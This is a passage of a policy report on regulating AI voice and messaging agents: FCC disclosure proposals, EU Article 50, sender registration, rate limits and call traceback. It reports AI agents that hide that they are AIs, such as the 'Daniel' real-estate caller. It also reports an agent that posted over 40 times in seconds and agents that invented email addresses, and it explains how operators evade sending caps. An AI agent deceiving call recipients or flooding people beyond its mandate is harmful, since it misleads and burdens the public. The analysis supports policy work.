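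The FCC also asked whether a tone or an icon could replace a spoken notice, and whether people should be able to refuse AI voices while still accepting a business's other automated calls. It noted that a separate consent for AI might confuse people who believed they had refused AI calls and then received some. Businesses with millions of existing consents would want to keep them, so the agency asked whether to apply the new wording only to future consents.

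The proposal would let callers with a speech or hearing disability use an AI-generated voice without meeting the TCPA's consent and identification requirements, provided the call contained no unsolicited advertising. This exception is sensible because a person still decides what the artificial voice says. Any future rule for agents will need to distinguish such calls from those in which the AI decides what to say.

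Comments closed in October 2024, and the FCC appears not to have adopted the proposal by early December 2026. Its next large notice, in October 2025, tended to favor fewer requirements for callers. *Look Who's Calling* (Hutnik and Wainwright, 2025) lists the phone number requirement for prerecorded calls among the rules the agency is considering amending. At present, an artificial-voice sales call to a home must include a number that accepts do-not-call requests during business hours. The FCC would require only that callers identify themselves with their telephone number. Some commenters replied that the existing rule helps investigators identify illegal calls. An AI agent could also comply with the existing rule easily, since it can answer its own line at any hour.

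### The request to exempt political calls

On 31 August 2026 Club for Growth, a conservative advocacy group, asked the FCC to let any political caller use artificial voices, including AI-generated ones, for noncommercial political calls to mobile phones without prior consent. The Dispute Index lists the conditions the group offered: an automated way to opt out, a do-not-call list for each caller and a monthly limit on calls to each line. These conditions already apply to noncommercial recorded calls to home landlines. None of them requires callers to tell voters that the voice is an AI.

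The group's president, David McIntosh, argues that the FCC already exempts some calls about package deliveries and bank accounts, and that calls to voters deserve at least as much constitutional protection as calls about parcels. ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026) also reports the group's claims that AI callers could reach voters in more languages and make polls more accurate. The group's best precedent is the 1992 landline exemption, since many households have given up their landlines and a campaign allowed to call only landlines will miss them.

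The constitutional argument for exempting political calls is weaker. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), political consultants challenged the TCPA's restriction on calls to mobile phones. The Supreme Court struck down an exception for calls collecting government debts, because it favoured speech on one subject, but left the restriction itself in place. An exemption for political calls would also favour speech on one subject. The comparison with delivery calls has limits too, because someone waiting for a parcel has usually ordered it, while a voter may have no connection with the campaign.

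Opponents focus on the volume of calls and the risk of deception. Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the three FCC commissioners, predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation". In a National Consumer Law Center statement, *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, Rouzer (2026) warns of deepfakes that copy familiar voices. EPIC, a privacy group, told the FCC that there is no workable definition of a political call. That objection is especially serious for agents, because a regulator can classify a recording by its fixed script, while an agent might open with a question about taxes and finish by asking for a donation.

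Some laws against deceiving or intimidating voters would still apply if the FCC granted the request. But the consent rule is easier to enforce than those laws, because an investigator doesn't have to prove that a message was false or that the caller meant to mislead anyone. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology told the Associated Press that an exemption could weaken a major deterrent. His view fits the outcome of one TCPA case, in which two men had to pay about $5.1 million for 2020 robocalls that falsely warned voters about the dangers of postal voting.

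The FCC took comments until 19 October. EPIC's account of 30 October reports no decision, and the FCC appears not to have made one by early December, so the consent rule stayed in force for the midterm elections on 3 November.

### The calls from "Daniel"

Shortly before going on air in 2026, a Brisbane radio host received calls from a "real estate assistant" that introduced itself as Daniel and tried to start a conversation about selling property. She took several minutes to realise that Daniel was an AI, according to the ADM+S Centre's *AI cold-calling "real estate assistant" raises issues of consent, trust and transparency* (2026). The agent did not say so at first, or mention that it was recording the call. Australian law generally requires callers to disclose recording before the conversation begins.

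A human first name made the problem worse because it sounds like identification, but nobody can look up "Daniel" or complain about him. The US rules would have required the agent to give the name of the business at the start of the call, but not to say that it was an AI. If it had called a mobile phone, the business would also have needed her consent.

Jean Burgess, a professor at Queensland University of Technology, said businesses can instruct such agents to stay in role and keep steering the conversation back to the sale, so an agent may not give a straight answer even when someone asks whether it is human. Burgess was describing how these systems generally work and had not seen Daniel's instructions. This matters for writing disclosure rules because some laws require an answer only when the person asks.

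### Europe and the US states

The EU has the broadest duty. Article 50 of its AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Providers are the companies that develop AI systems or put them on the market under their own name. The information must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and the amendments that postponed other parts of the Act did not change that date.

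Article 50 covers phone calls, texts and emails, regardless of who started the conversation. A patient in Lyon who called a dentist's AI agent would be entitled to notice, but a patient making the same call in Ohio would not be under the FCC's proposal. Article 50 is weakest in its exception for obvious cases, because a seller might argue that everyone now expects a booking line to be automated. Yet the Brisbane host, who worked in radio, still needed several minutes to notice that the voice was an AI.

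Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to build in the notice, whereas the FCC proposed to put the duty on the caller. The EU rule suits agents better because a dentist who buys a finished product can't easily change how it opens a call, and a provider can build in a notice that the dentist's instructions can't remove. But Article 50 doesn't require the agent to name the dentist, and it doesn't cover consent. A separate EU directive on electronic privacy requires prior consent for marketing by automated calling systems and, in most cases, by email. It also forbids marketing emails that conceal the sender's identity.

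US states have chosen narrower rules:

- **Utah** requires businesses that use generative AI in consumer transactions to disclose it when a person clearly asks. People in licensed occupations, such as dentists, must disclose it at the outset of high-risk interactions, such as those that collect health information to give personal advice.
- **Maine** forbids businesses to use an AI chatbot in a way that could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human, unless they give a clear notice. Its definition includes spoken conversation.
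- **California** has a 2019 law against using bots to deceive people online about a sale or a vote. Since 2025 a separate law on automatic dialling machines has required the person introducing a prerecorded message to say if it uses an artificial voice.

California's second law adds AI to a rule written for recorded calls, in which a person comes on the line first, gets permission and then plays a message. The rule fits AI agents poorly because a call from an agent that talks for itself involves no such person and arguably no prerecorded message. Maine's rule fits much better because it depends on what the consumer is likely to believe. Utah's general rule would have helped the Brisbane host only once she was suspicious enough to ask, and only if Daniel's instructions let the agent answer.

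### Verified names on the screen

A spoken disclosure comes after the patient has picked up, and it is only as reliable as the caller. In October 2025 the FCC proposed requiring phone companies, in some cases, to send verified caller information before the patient answers. Some phones show a green tick or similar mark when a call has an A-level attestation. Under the proposal, a terminating provider that chose to send the phone such a mark would also have to send a verified caller name or other verified details. Providers that sent no mark would not have to add anything (Federal Register, 2025).

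The agency's reason is that people misread the mark. An A attestation concerns the caller's right to use the number, but the FCC's *Ninth Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking in CG Docket No. 17-59* (2025) raises the concern that consumers take the mark as an assurance that the call is not a scam. ABA Banking Journal (2026) notes that an A attestation also makes a call eligible for commercial branding of this kind, so a wrong attestation can make a fraudulent call look trustworthy.

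Many phones already show callers' names, which the terminating provider looks up by number in databases. Phone companies and their suppliers told the FCC that the entries are often out of date and that some callers plant false ones. The proposed system would require the originating provider to take reasonable steps to verify any name it sends. The FCC is also considering whether to require rich call data for this purpose and whether to make a verified name a condition of A-level attestation.

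When the booking agent calls, the patient's screen might show the practice's name before anyone speaks. This would add a good deal to a spoken disclosure, because the agent could not change the name during the call and a company other than the caller would have checked it. It would help less if the originating provider checked only its own customer, because patients might then see the name of a software firm they had never heard of.

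A verified name also wouldn't show that the caller is an AI. It could make an undisclosed agent more convincing, since people who see their dentist's name may assume that a person from the office is speaking. A fraudster could also register a real company with a reassuring name and get that name verified. Several commenters, including T-Mobile and consumer groups, reminded the FCC that a caller whose identity is known may still be calling illegally.

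The FCC cites a survey by TNS in which 73% of people said they would answer if they saw the caller's name, 76% if they also saw a logo and 78% if they saw the reason for the call too. TNS sells branded calling, and people may answer less often than they say they would. Even in TNS's figures, nearly all the benefit comes from the name, and the logo and reason together add only five points. That is a reason to prioritize verifying names over logos.

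### Whether disclosure changes what people do

The most relevant experiment, *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019), randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to receive sales calls from human workers or a voice bot. When the bot did not disclose that it was a bot, it sold as much as proficient workers and about four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it disclosed this at the start of the call, purchases fell by about 80%. Customers were curter after the disclosure and thought the same bot less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The drop in purchases was smaller when the bot disclosed late in the call and among customers with more experience of AI.

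The result comes from purchases by real customers, which makes it stronger evidence than a survey. But the calls followed a tight script, and people in 2019 had little experience talking to capable AI. The drop may well be smaller today. It may also be smaller for a call about an appointment the patient wants to keep than for a sales call the customer would happily end.

Disclosure seems to have less effect when the AI is making an argument. Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed about 1,600 Americans an AI-written message on a policy question and told some of them that an AI had written it. Most believed the label, but it didn't significantly reduce the message's effect on their views. Similarly, Heiding and colleagues found that a scam caller's persuasiveness mattered whether or not people suspected the caller was an AI. Knowing that a caller is an AI gives people a reason to hang up, but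 not much protection if they stay on the line.

The sales experiment also shows why voluntary disclosure is unlikely to work. A company that discloses at the start of its calls could lose most of its sales to a competitor that doesn't. Companies could reduce that loss by disclosing late, so a rule should specify when they must disclose, as Article 50 does.

### Operators who won't comply

The usual objection to disclosure rules is that only honest operators will follow them, and for fraud this is right. A criminal who is already lying about calling from a bank won't admit that the voice is an AI. Disclosure rules might even help such callers if people came to assume that any caller who doesn't mention AI must be human. Pennycook and colleagues (2020) found a similar effect with news headlines: when some false headlines carried warnings, readers were more likely to believe the false ones without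 warnings. Regulators who introduce a disclosure rule should therefore avoid telling the public that it will help people recognise AI callers.

But much of the contact that annoys people comes from identifiable businesses. The company behind Daniel was presumably trying to sell property, and it would probably have changed the first sentence of its script if it had faced a clear legal duty to disclose, backed by a penalty. A missing disclosure is also easy to prove, because a recording of the first few seconds of the call is enough, whereas proving fraud requires showing what the caller intended.

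The issuing platform can close part of the remaining gap. When its own model generates the voice, it can play a fixed opening before the model speaks, such as "This is an AI assistant calling for Elm Street Dental", and take the name from its verified customer records. The operator then can't remove the notice or change the business name in it by instructing the model. The platform could add a similar line to the first message in texts and emails. This control wouldn't cover operators who connect an agent directly to a carrier, as Nous Research's Hermes agent allows, or anyone using a platform that doesn't check its customers' names.

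## Registering senders and limiting how much an agent may send

A rate limit caps how many calls or messages an account may send in a given time. It stops Elm Street Dental from calling a patient every week, while a fixed opening line only tells the patient that an AI is calling for the practice. The limit works even if the caller is dishonest. Phone companies and mail hosts have used rate limits for years, often together with registration, which ties the allowance to a known business.

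### The choices in a limit

Most platforms count calls or messages, which is easy but treats a reply to a patient the same as a cold call to a stranger. The small texting company senderZ instead limits how many new numbers a customer can text each day, but not how often the customer can text people already reached, according to its *Limits and throughput*. This kind of cap would have stopped AI Village's agents early in their run of thank-you emails, while still letting the booking agent exchange six texts with a patient about Thursday. It wouldn't limit weekly whitening offers, because the patients are all existing contacts. Limiting those requires counting how often each recipient is contacted. Platforms could also count complaints, which come closest to measuring annoyance but arrive only after the unwanted messages have been sent.

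The period a limit covers matters more for agents than for people, because an agent can use up a day's allowance in seconds. In January 2026 Adi Singh of AgentMail told an agent to get other agents to sign up "any way you see fit". It opened an account on a social network for agents and published more than 40 posts within a few seconds (Singh 2026, *The next trillion users need an identity*). A limit of 100 posts a day would not have slowed it. Nylas' *Agent email policies* recommends an hourly cap as well as a daily one for this reason. Nylas restarts its daily count at midnight UTC, so a free account could send 200 emails just before midnight and 200 just after. Amazon's email service prevents this by counting over a rolling 24 hours, according to AWS's *Managing your Amazon SES sending limits*.

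A sending limit can apply to a number, an account or an operator. A customer can get around a limit on a number by renting another number. According to SignalWire's *Rate limits*, the phone company counts all of a customer's projects together. But a customer with two accounts still gets two allowances. Only a limit on the operator prevents this, and whoever enforces it must know who the operator is.

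Finally, a provider has to decide what raises or lowers a sender's limit. Konnectd, a phone service for businesses, raises it with the account's age. A new account may send 100 texts on its first day and 3,000 on its seventh, so a spammer can get the higher limit by waiting a week. Cloudflare's *Limits* describes a daily email quota that starts low and rises with the customer's record of deliveries and good standing. For RCS, the successor to ordinary text messaging, Google sets a limit per recipient based on the business's conduct. A business with a high reputation may send one person eight opening messages in 28 days, and a business with a low reputation may send two.

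### US business texting

A business that texts from an ordinary ten-digit US number registers itself as a "brand" under its tax number, and each purpose it texts for as a "campaign". The Campaign Registry, the central register that wireless carriers consult, holds both. A vetting firm then scores the brand from 0 to 100, and the score largely determines how much the business can send. The current figures come from Telnyx's *10DLC Rate Limits & Throughput*:

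| Vetting score | AT&T: texts per minute, per campaign | T-Mobile: texts per day, per business |
|---|---|---|
| 75–100 | 2,400 is the next tier down; this tier gets 4,500 | 200,000 |
| 50–74 | 2,400 | 40,000 |
| 25–49 | 240 | 10,000 |
| 1–24, or not vetted | 240 | 2,000 |
| Sole proprietor | 15 | 1,000 |

Verizon publishes no figures and filters texts by their content instead.

To score well, a business needs a live website that matches its registration, a legal name that matches its tax records, a verifiable address and a phone number that appears in a web search. An AI can't change the tax records, but a fraudster could still register under a real company's details. The registry therefore now makes public companies prove that their contact email belongs to them. Twilio's *Authentication+ for Public Brand A2P 10DLC Registrations* warned that companies that had not done so by 30 January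 2026 would have their campaigns suspended.

The best feature of this system is that T-Mobile's cap applies to the whole business. Twilio's *US A2P 10DLC* explains that the cap covers everything sent to T-Mobile customers under one tax number, through any messaging platform. A business therefore can't raise its cap by renting more numbers or opening accounts elsewhere. The wait for review also helps, because a fraudster who loses a registration has to go through another campaign review. Twilio's *T-Mobile Daily Message Limits for Long Code Messaging with A2P 10DLC* mentions reviews of 10 to 15 days.

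The system does much less to limit honest businesses that text too often. Even without vetting, the dental practice could text 2,000 T-Mobile customers a day. Its 3,000 patients use several carriers, so it could probably send them all the whitening offer in one day. The score also depends more on the business's identity than on its behavior. Twilio's *Message throughput MPS and Trust Scores for A2P 10DLC in the US* describes scores as static, although carriers can cut the allowance of a campaign that breaks their rules.

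### Bulk email

Gmail and Yahoo keep no register of senders and judge a domain by the mail it sends. Gmail treats a domain as a bulk sender once it sends close to 5,000 messages to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, mail from subdomains counts towards the total and the status is permanent. A bulk sender must authenticate its mail with SPF, DKIM and DMARC and include a one-click unsubscribe option in marketing messages. It should also keep user spam reports below 0.1% of messages and never let them reach 0.3%. For 5,000 emails in a day, those thresholds are five and 15 reports.

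Delivery gets worse as complaints rise. If a sender's complaint rate goes above 0.3%, Google also stops helping with delivery problems until the rate has stayed below that level for seven days. Since November 2025, Google has rejected more of the mail that breaks its rules.

Yahoo declines to give a volume threshold in its *FAQs*, which makes it harder for spammers to stay just below one but also harder for honest senders to plan. Yahoo uses the same 0.3% complaint limit. Marcel Becker, a product director there, told the email company Mailgun that Yahoo chose the figure because other programmes already required it. The limit is therefore an industry convention, and nobody seems to have derived it from how much unwanted mail people will tolerate.

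Google reported that its users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages after the rules took effect, a drop of 265 billion in 2024, according to Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. The drop shows that senders complied, but not that people received less spam or fraud, since a fraudster can authenticate a domain too. Valimail, which sells DMARC services, adds that most marketers published the weakest DMARC policy, which asks mail hosts to take no action against forged messages. Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* gives a figure closer to actual harm, with users reporting 35% fewer scams in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier. Google credits its new security features in general, so the sender rules may account for only part of the fall.

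Gmail counts emails by domain, so if 500 agents on a platform's default domain each send ten emails a day to Gmail users, Gmail treats them as a single bulk sender. Even an operator who sends only ten emails a day then has to meet the bulk-sender rules.

### Caps on calls exempt from consent

US rules also limit some calls by counting how many one person receives. The FCC lets callers use an artificial voice without consent for certain purposes, provided they call rarely and honour requests to stop. eCFR's *Delivery restrictions*, in the online edition of US federal regulations, sets out the caps as of July 2026:

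- A charity, a noncommercial caller or a business that isn't advertising may call a home line three times in any 30 days.
- A healthcare provider may contact a patient once a day and three times a week. On mobile phones, texts count towards the same total.
- A bank may send a customer's mobile phone three messages about a suspected fraud or similar event over three days.
- A parcel company may send one notice per package, with up to two more if it needs a signature and nobody was in.

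The exemptions for mobile phones apply only if the call is free to the recipient and doesn't count against their plan's minutes or texts. They exclude advertising, but the practice's reminder about Thursday could qualify.

These caps protect patients better than limiting an agent to 60 or 600 calls a day would, because a patient doesn't care how many other people the agent has called. The caps don't apply if the patient consents, and a Federal Register notice confirms that consent for calls to home lines can be oral. An agent could therefore ask during one call for permission to make more. The caps also apply to each caller separately, so ten businesses may each make three calls. Phone companies don't count the calls, so someone who wants to prove that a call was the fourth needs a record of the first three, ideally from the platform.

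The same regulations contain an older limit on telemarketing that AI agents can avoid. A telemarketer may abandon no more than 3% of the calls that people answer, and a call counts as abandoned if no salesperson comes on the line within two seconds. In effect, the number of staff limits how fast a business can dial. An AI agent can always start talking within two seconds, which satisfies the rule if the person called has given written consent, so a business using agents can dial as fast as its platform allows.

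### Singapore's register of sender names

In many countries a business can send texts that show a name, such as a bank's, instead of a number. Fraudsters used the same names to send texts that could look just like the bank's. After a surge in text scams, Singapore set up a full register of sender names in March 2022, and phone companies began blocking texts that misused a registered name. Registration became compulsory on 31 January 2023. Since then, texts under unregistered names have been labelled "Likely-SCAM", as Singapore's telecoms regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), announced in *Enhanced measures against scam SMS* (2023). Businesses need a Singapore company number to register, and according to Alibaba Cloud this includes foreign businesses.

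IMDA (2022) found that reported text scams fell to about a third of their earlier level in the months after the launch. The news report *Singapore to tag unregistered SMS senders as likely scam* gives the regulator's figure as a 64% fall between the last quarter of 2021 and the second quarter of 2022. Registration was still voluntary then, and only a little over 120 organisations had joined.

The register probably didn't cause all of the fall. In the same report, text scams made up 10% of all scam reports in 2021 and 8% in the second quarter of 2022, a much smaller change. This is most likely because the last quarter of 2021 was exceptionally bad, in which case some of the fall would have happened anyway. Phone companies also began scanning texts for scams in 2022, according to IMDA.

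Fraud as a whole also continued. Singapore's police recorded 51,501 scams in 2024, well after registration became compulsory, and 37,308 in 2025, according to The Online Citizen's *Scam cases in Singapore fall 27.6 per cent in first recorded decrease* (2026). The register was meant to make one form of impersonation harder, and it did. It covers sender names, so it doesn't apply to an agent that texts from an ordinary phone number.

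### What issuing platforms allow

Platforms that serve agents have set their own limits, which differ widely:

| Platform | Limit | Who can be contacted |
|---|---|---|
| AgentMail, agent that signed itself up | 10 emails a day | Only the person named at sign-up |
| AgentMail, free plan | 100 emails a day | Anyone |
| Nylas, free plan | 200 emails a day per account, 3,000 a month in total | Anyone |
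| Nylas, paid plan | No daily cap; extra charge above 10,000 a month | Anyone |
| Telnyx, trial account | 100 calls a day, 10 an hour, two at once | Only one verified number at a time |
| Bland AI, agent plan | 50 calls a day, 20 an hour, one at a time; 100 texts a day | US and Canadian numbers |
| Newo.ai, default number | 10 calls a day per agent | Not specified |

AgentMail's *What are the rate limits?* lets an unverified agent email only its own human. Telnyx's *Trial Accounts Privileges & Limitations* sets the same limit on calls and texts. Before any machine-generated voice, Telnyx plays a notice that the call is automated and gives an address for reporting abuse. If those terms also govern the trial accounts that agents open for themselves, an agent with an unknown owner can't use Telnyx to call the public. InboxAPI, a small inbox company, lets each account write to five outside addresses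 at a time.

Most of these restrictions end once a customer pays. Nylas' *Agent Account usage limits* shows how a platform can then restrict accounts based on their conduct. Nylas reviews an account when 5% of its emails go to addresses that don't exist or 0.1% draw a complaint, and stops it from sending when those rates reach 10% or 0.5%. The limit on nonexistent addresses would have caught the AI Village agents that made up most of their charity addresses. In *Buying a Twilio number*, Newo.ai, which sells AI agents to businesses, advises customers to get around its limit of ten calls by connecting their own Twilio number. The limit protects Newo.ai's numbers but leaves Twilio to protect the public.

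### An illustration: 1,800 calls in one day

The figures in this example are invented, apart from the prices. A fraudster wants to call 1,800 of the practice's patients in one day, before the practice can warn them. The platform lets an unverified account make up to 100 calls a day, to anyone, so the fraudster needs 1,800 ÷ 100 = 18 accounts.

Whether that is an obstacle depends on the price of an account. At $3, the monthly price of a number from AgentPhone, 18 accounts cost $54, or 3 cents a call. An account that costs *c*, allows *L* calls a day and survives for *d* days before the platform closes it adds *c* ÷ (*L* × *d*) to the cost of each call. Heiding and colleagues estimated that a profitable AI scam caller earns $1 to $3 an hour, which is 5 to 15 cents a call at 20 calls an hour. A $3 account that lasts one day would take a fifth of the profit at the upper figure and three-fifths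 at the lower. To remove all the profit at the upper figure, an account would have to cost $15, or $450 if the platform took 30 days to close it.

A daily cap mainly raises the price of making many calls quickly. On Bland AI's plan, which now costs $29.99 a month after a cheaper first month, making 1,800 calls in one day would take 36 accounts and about $1,080, or 60 cents a call. Two accounts could make the same calls over a month for about $60. Closing accounts quickly therefore does as much to limit bulk calling as making them expensive.

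Agents make accounts easier to open. An agent that can solve Telnyx's sign-up puzzle can solve it 18 times, and computing puzzles like InboxAPI's take little computing power. If an agent can easily open more accounts, a sending cap on each one does almost nothing to limit its total, unless unverified accounts can't reach strangers at all.

The platform could also lower the cap. At 50 calls a day, the fraudster would need 36 accounts, but the practice, which has one account and needs to make 60 calls a day, would fall ten short every day. Verification burdens the practice much less because the dentist only has to prove who they are once. The fraudster would need 18 identities. If the platform then counts all of an operator's accounts together, 18 accounts under one name share 100 calls a day, and the burst takes 18 days.

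The practice's 60 calls fit comfortably under that cap. An hourly cap of ten, like the one on Telnyx's trial accounts, would spread them over six hours, which is fine on an ordinary day but not when a dentist falls ill and the agent has to reach 20 patients before nine. Bland AI's plan allows ample minutes, 1,000 a day, but would stop the agent after 50 calls. At 50 calls a day, the whitening campaign of 3,000 calls would take 60 days, although the minutes alone would allow it in three. A sensible platform would start the practice at 100 calls a day and raise the limit once it had verified the practice and seen a few weeks of normal traffic.

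T-Mobile's cap applies to an operator's total texts across platforms, but no US rule treats calls the same way. An operator with accounts at three companies therefore gets three calling allowances, even if each company checks its customers well.

### How limits fail

The most common way around a limit is to spread the traffic across many accounts, and some companies openly sell this. AgentMail advises customers to send ten emails from each of 100 inboxes instead of 1,000 from one, partly to avoid throttling by mail hosts. CallSine's *How the agent manages deliverability and platform limits* describes a sales agent that rotates between inboxes and sends no more than 30 to 50 emails a day from each. ListKit's *What are sending limits and how are they set in my inboxes* explains how 40 inboxes add up to 1,000 emails a day. These services present the practice as a way to protect the sender's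 reputation, and many of their customers are ordinary businesses. But recipients get just as much mail, and the host's limit no longer caps the sender's total.

When operators evade a cap by splitting their traffic across many accounts, the average account sends less but the platform's total volume hardly changes. An unusual number of accounts also stop just below the limit, and these may share a payment card, a creation date or a script. A platform can find such groups among its own customers, but if an operator spreads traffic over several platforms, only the carriers and mail hosts that receive it can see the pattern.

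A cap also can't catch a fraudster who needs only a few calls. One call to a family in the cloned voice of a distressed sister is well within every limit in the table, and so is the email in an ATHR scam, where the victim makes the call. The platform's traffic records will look normal, but victims' reports will show fewer cases with larger losses. Singapore's figures for 2025 fit that pattern. Cases fell by 27.6% but losses by only 17.9%, so the average loss per case rose by about 13%, and reports of scammers posing as officials more than doubled. Other causes could explain these figures, including a change in the kinds of investment fraud, but the figures are still a reason not to judge a limit by the number of cases alone.

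Limits also stop honest senders. In the forum thread *AI agent calls rate limits*, a customer of the voice-agent company Retell describes having test agents call the business's real agents until they were suspended, and not being able to tell whether Retell or a phone company was responsible. Complaint thresholds are especially hard on small senders. If Nylas judged the practice on its last 1,000 emails, one complaint would put the practice under review and five would stop its mail, including appointment reminders that patients want.

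Operators can't see some of this harm. When a Nylas account exceeds its daily quota, the agent can still add an appointment to the calendar, but the patient never gets the invitation. On Bland AI's plan, a patient who calls while the agent is on another call hears a busy message, and an agent that has used up its texts stops replying to incoming messages. Twilio used to warn customers at 50% and 70% of T-Mobile's daily cap, but *T-Mobile A2P 10DLC Daily Limit Warning Error Codes 30025, 30026, and 30027* (2026) announced the end of these warnings in May, so the first sign of reaching the cap is now a failed message.

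A platform can tell whether its limit is too low by tracking two signs of mistaken blocks: accounts that hit the limit with few or no complaints against them, and suspensions that it reverses on appeal. It can also avoid many mistaken blocks by not counting replies toward the limit, since a patient who has just texted a medical practice is waiting for an answer.

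## Tracing abuse back to the operator

When a scam call gets past the sending limits, the victim knows the number displayed, which may be false, and roughly when the call came. To find the caller, US phone companies use traceback, following the call from company to company back to its source. Email has no equally systematic tracing process.

### From a complaint to a customer

Suppose an agent posing as Elm Street Dental persuades a patient to read out a card number. The patient can complain to the police, the state attorney general or the FCC, but can't start a traceback. An FCC rule requires every US phone company to answer traceback requests within 24 hours, but only requests from the FCC, law enforcement or an industry consortium. Congress provided for a single consortium. The Industry Traceback Group (ITG), which the trade association USTelecom set up, has held that role since July 2020,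 according to the FCC's *Enforcement Bureau Requests Information on the Status of Private-Led Traceback Efforts* (2026).

The ITG traces only a sample of suspicious calls. It finds them through honeypots, call-analytics software and referrals from police and companies, as its director explained to Congress (Bercu, 2025, *Prepared Testimony of Joshua M. Bercu*). The patient's complaint therefore leads to a trace only if someone passes it on. The trace then runs as follows:

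1. The ITG gives the patient's phone company the details of the call. That company finds the call in its records and names the company that handed it over.
2. The ITG asks that company the same question, and so on up the chain.
3. The originating provider reports that the call came from one of its own customers and identifies that customer. It usually then warns the customer or closes the account.

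Crexendo's *How To Respond to an ITG Traceback Request*, the phone company's guide for its staff, tells them to collect the calling and called numbers, the exact time of the call, the point where it entered the network and the caller ID attestation. They must also find out whether the calling number belongs to Crexendo, one of its customers or neither.

USTelecom's *For Providers*, an undated guide, puts the average trace at about three days and the average step at under 12 hours. Some companies reply automatically within seconds. Urgent traces can finish sooner than the average. When someone phoned a threat to a rural high school in West Virginia in 2025, the ITG took a few hours to find the originating provider and put the state police in touch with it. The police learned that the call wasn't local and could clear the school.

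These times leave out the wait before a trace request reaches the phone company that can identify the account. The FCC's *Order* (2026) against nine phone companies lists 51 traceback requests with the date of each call. Some requests reached the company within a day of the call, and one took nearly 20 days. A fraudster who drops a number after one afternoon will usually be gone before the request arrives, so the trace can identify the account but seldom interrupts the scam.

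### What the traces find

The Industry Traceback Group (2025) reports that it completed or attempted 5,014 US tracebacks in 2024, more than 800 of them on referrals from law enforcement. Robocalls accounted for 3,606 of the tracebacks, and live scam calls aimed at particular people accounted for the other 1,408, up from 607 a year earlier. The robocall traces took an average of 4.9 steps and identified 714 phone companies, 275 of them for the first time. The group also received 330 subpoenas and other investigative demands, up from 198.

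The pace seems to have risen since. If the ITG numbers its cases sequentially, the case numbers in the FCC's order imply about 4,400 new cases between late February and early December 2024 and nearly 8,000 in the following seven months. Even so, a few thousand traces are very few compared with billions of robocalls. They help find phone companies that keep appearing at the source of bad calls, but they offer little to an individual victim.

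The originating provider warned the caller or closed the account in 69% of completed robocall traces in 2024, down from 84% in 2023. The Industry Traceback Group counts warnings and closures together, though they are very different outcomes. A warning might be enough to stop a dental practice from calling its patients too often, but a fraudster would just open another account.

Many traces end without a useful name, sometimes because the call came from abroad, where the 24-hour rule doesn't apply. TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025* reports that about half of all traces ended with a foreign source in 2020 and fewer than 10% in 2025. Part of that drop may be due to fewer foreign companies admitting that they are foreign, since the ITG relies on companies to report their own country. Bercu told Congress that some callers set up shell companies with throwaway web domains to appear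 American. Others have moved to SIM boxes inside the United States.

In about 7% of completed traces in 2024, the phone company said that an intruder had used its customer's system or account. This is sometimes true. *Prepared Testimony of Kevin Rupy* (Rupy, 2026) cites ITG findings that about 45 traces in 2025 led to spoofed calls with an A attestation that came from hacked calling platforms. But the claim can also be an excuse, and only the platform's login records can show whether to believe it. A growing number of phone companies reply that they can't find the call, which stops the trace. The ITG has responded by holding the next company down the chain responsible, since it named the company that can't find the call as the source.

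Resale can also make a trace fail, because each company may truthfully name a reseller as its customer. The FCC is considering whether to let companies resell phone numbers only once, which would shorten the chains of resellers. INCOMPAS (2026), which represents phone companies that compete with the largest carriers, objects that the limit would disrupt wholesale arrangements that serve niche and business markets, and would not reduce illegal calls. A platform that rents numbers to a software firm, which passes them on to dentists, would probably have to change how it does business. Requiring every reseller to answer traces would serve the same purpose with less disruption, as long as the resellers kept adequate records.

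A traceback also starts from a call that someone received. In the ATHR scam, the victim calls the fraudster, so tracing the call to its source leads back to the victim. The ITG runs a separate procedure, trace-forward, to find out who answers a scammer's callback number, even if the calls are forwarded. Bercu asked Congress to recognise trace-forward in law, because no statute or FCC rule does so yet.

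### Removal from the network

If a phone company refuses to answer traceback requests, the FCC can exclude it from the US phone network by removing it from the Robocall Mitigation Database, a public register that opened in 2021. Every voice provider must file its business details and its plan for preventing illegal calls in the register, and promise under penalty of perjury to answer traceback requests within 24 hours. Phone companies may accept calls only from companies in the register, so a removed company can no longer pass calls to any US network, except emergency calls.

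The duty to file also covers resellers of internet-based phone service, according to the FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026). An issuing platform that counts as a reseller must therefore respond to trace requests itself, so a trace can continue past the carrier to the platform.

In December 2024 the FCC ordered 2,411 companies to correct their filings in the Robocall Mitigation Database or explain why they should stay in it. On 6 August 2025 it removed 185 companies that had appeared in traces as a source of calls, a gateway for calls from abroad, or a company that didn't answer. Later that month it made its largest removal, of over 1,200 companies. The law firm Wiley notes in *FCC Enforcement Action Removes Over 1200 Providers from Robocall Mitigation Database* that the legal ground was missing plans or information. Many of the 1,200 had also ignored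 traces, but the FCC didn't have to prove that to remove them.

The agency could remove so many companies at once because missing paperwork is quick to establish. But it is a poor measure of conduct, since a careless rural phone company may forget to file while a fraudster's filing is complete. Companies must now also renew their filings by 1 March each year and report changes within ten business days, according to Kelley Drye's *Important Robocall Regulatory Updates*.

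The FCC is slower to remove companies for ignoring traceback requests. On 13 November 2026 it removed eight companies and gave other providers two days to stop taking their calls (Keith, 2026, *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests*). The eight had left 47 requests unanswered. One of them, Advantage Investors, ignored 12 requests about calls made in February 2024. The Anti-Robocall Multistate Litigation Task Force (2025), a group of state attorneys general, warned it by letter in August 2025. The FCC sent its own notice that September, issued a final order with a 14-day deadline 11 months later, and removed the company two months after that deadline. Advantage Investors had 24 hours to answer but stayed on the network for more than two and a half years after it first failed to do so.

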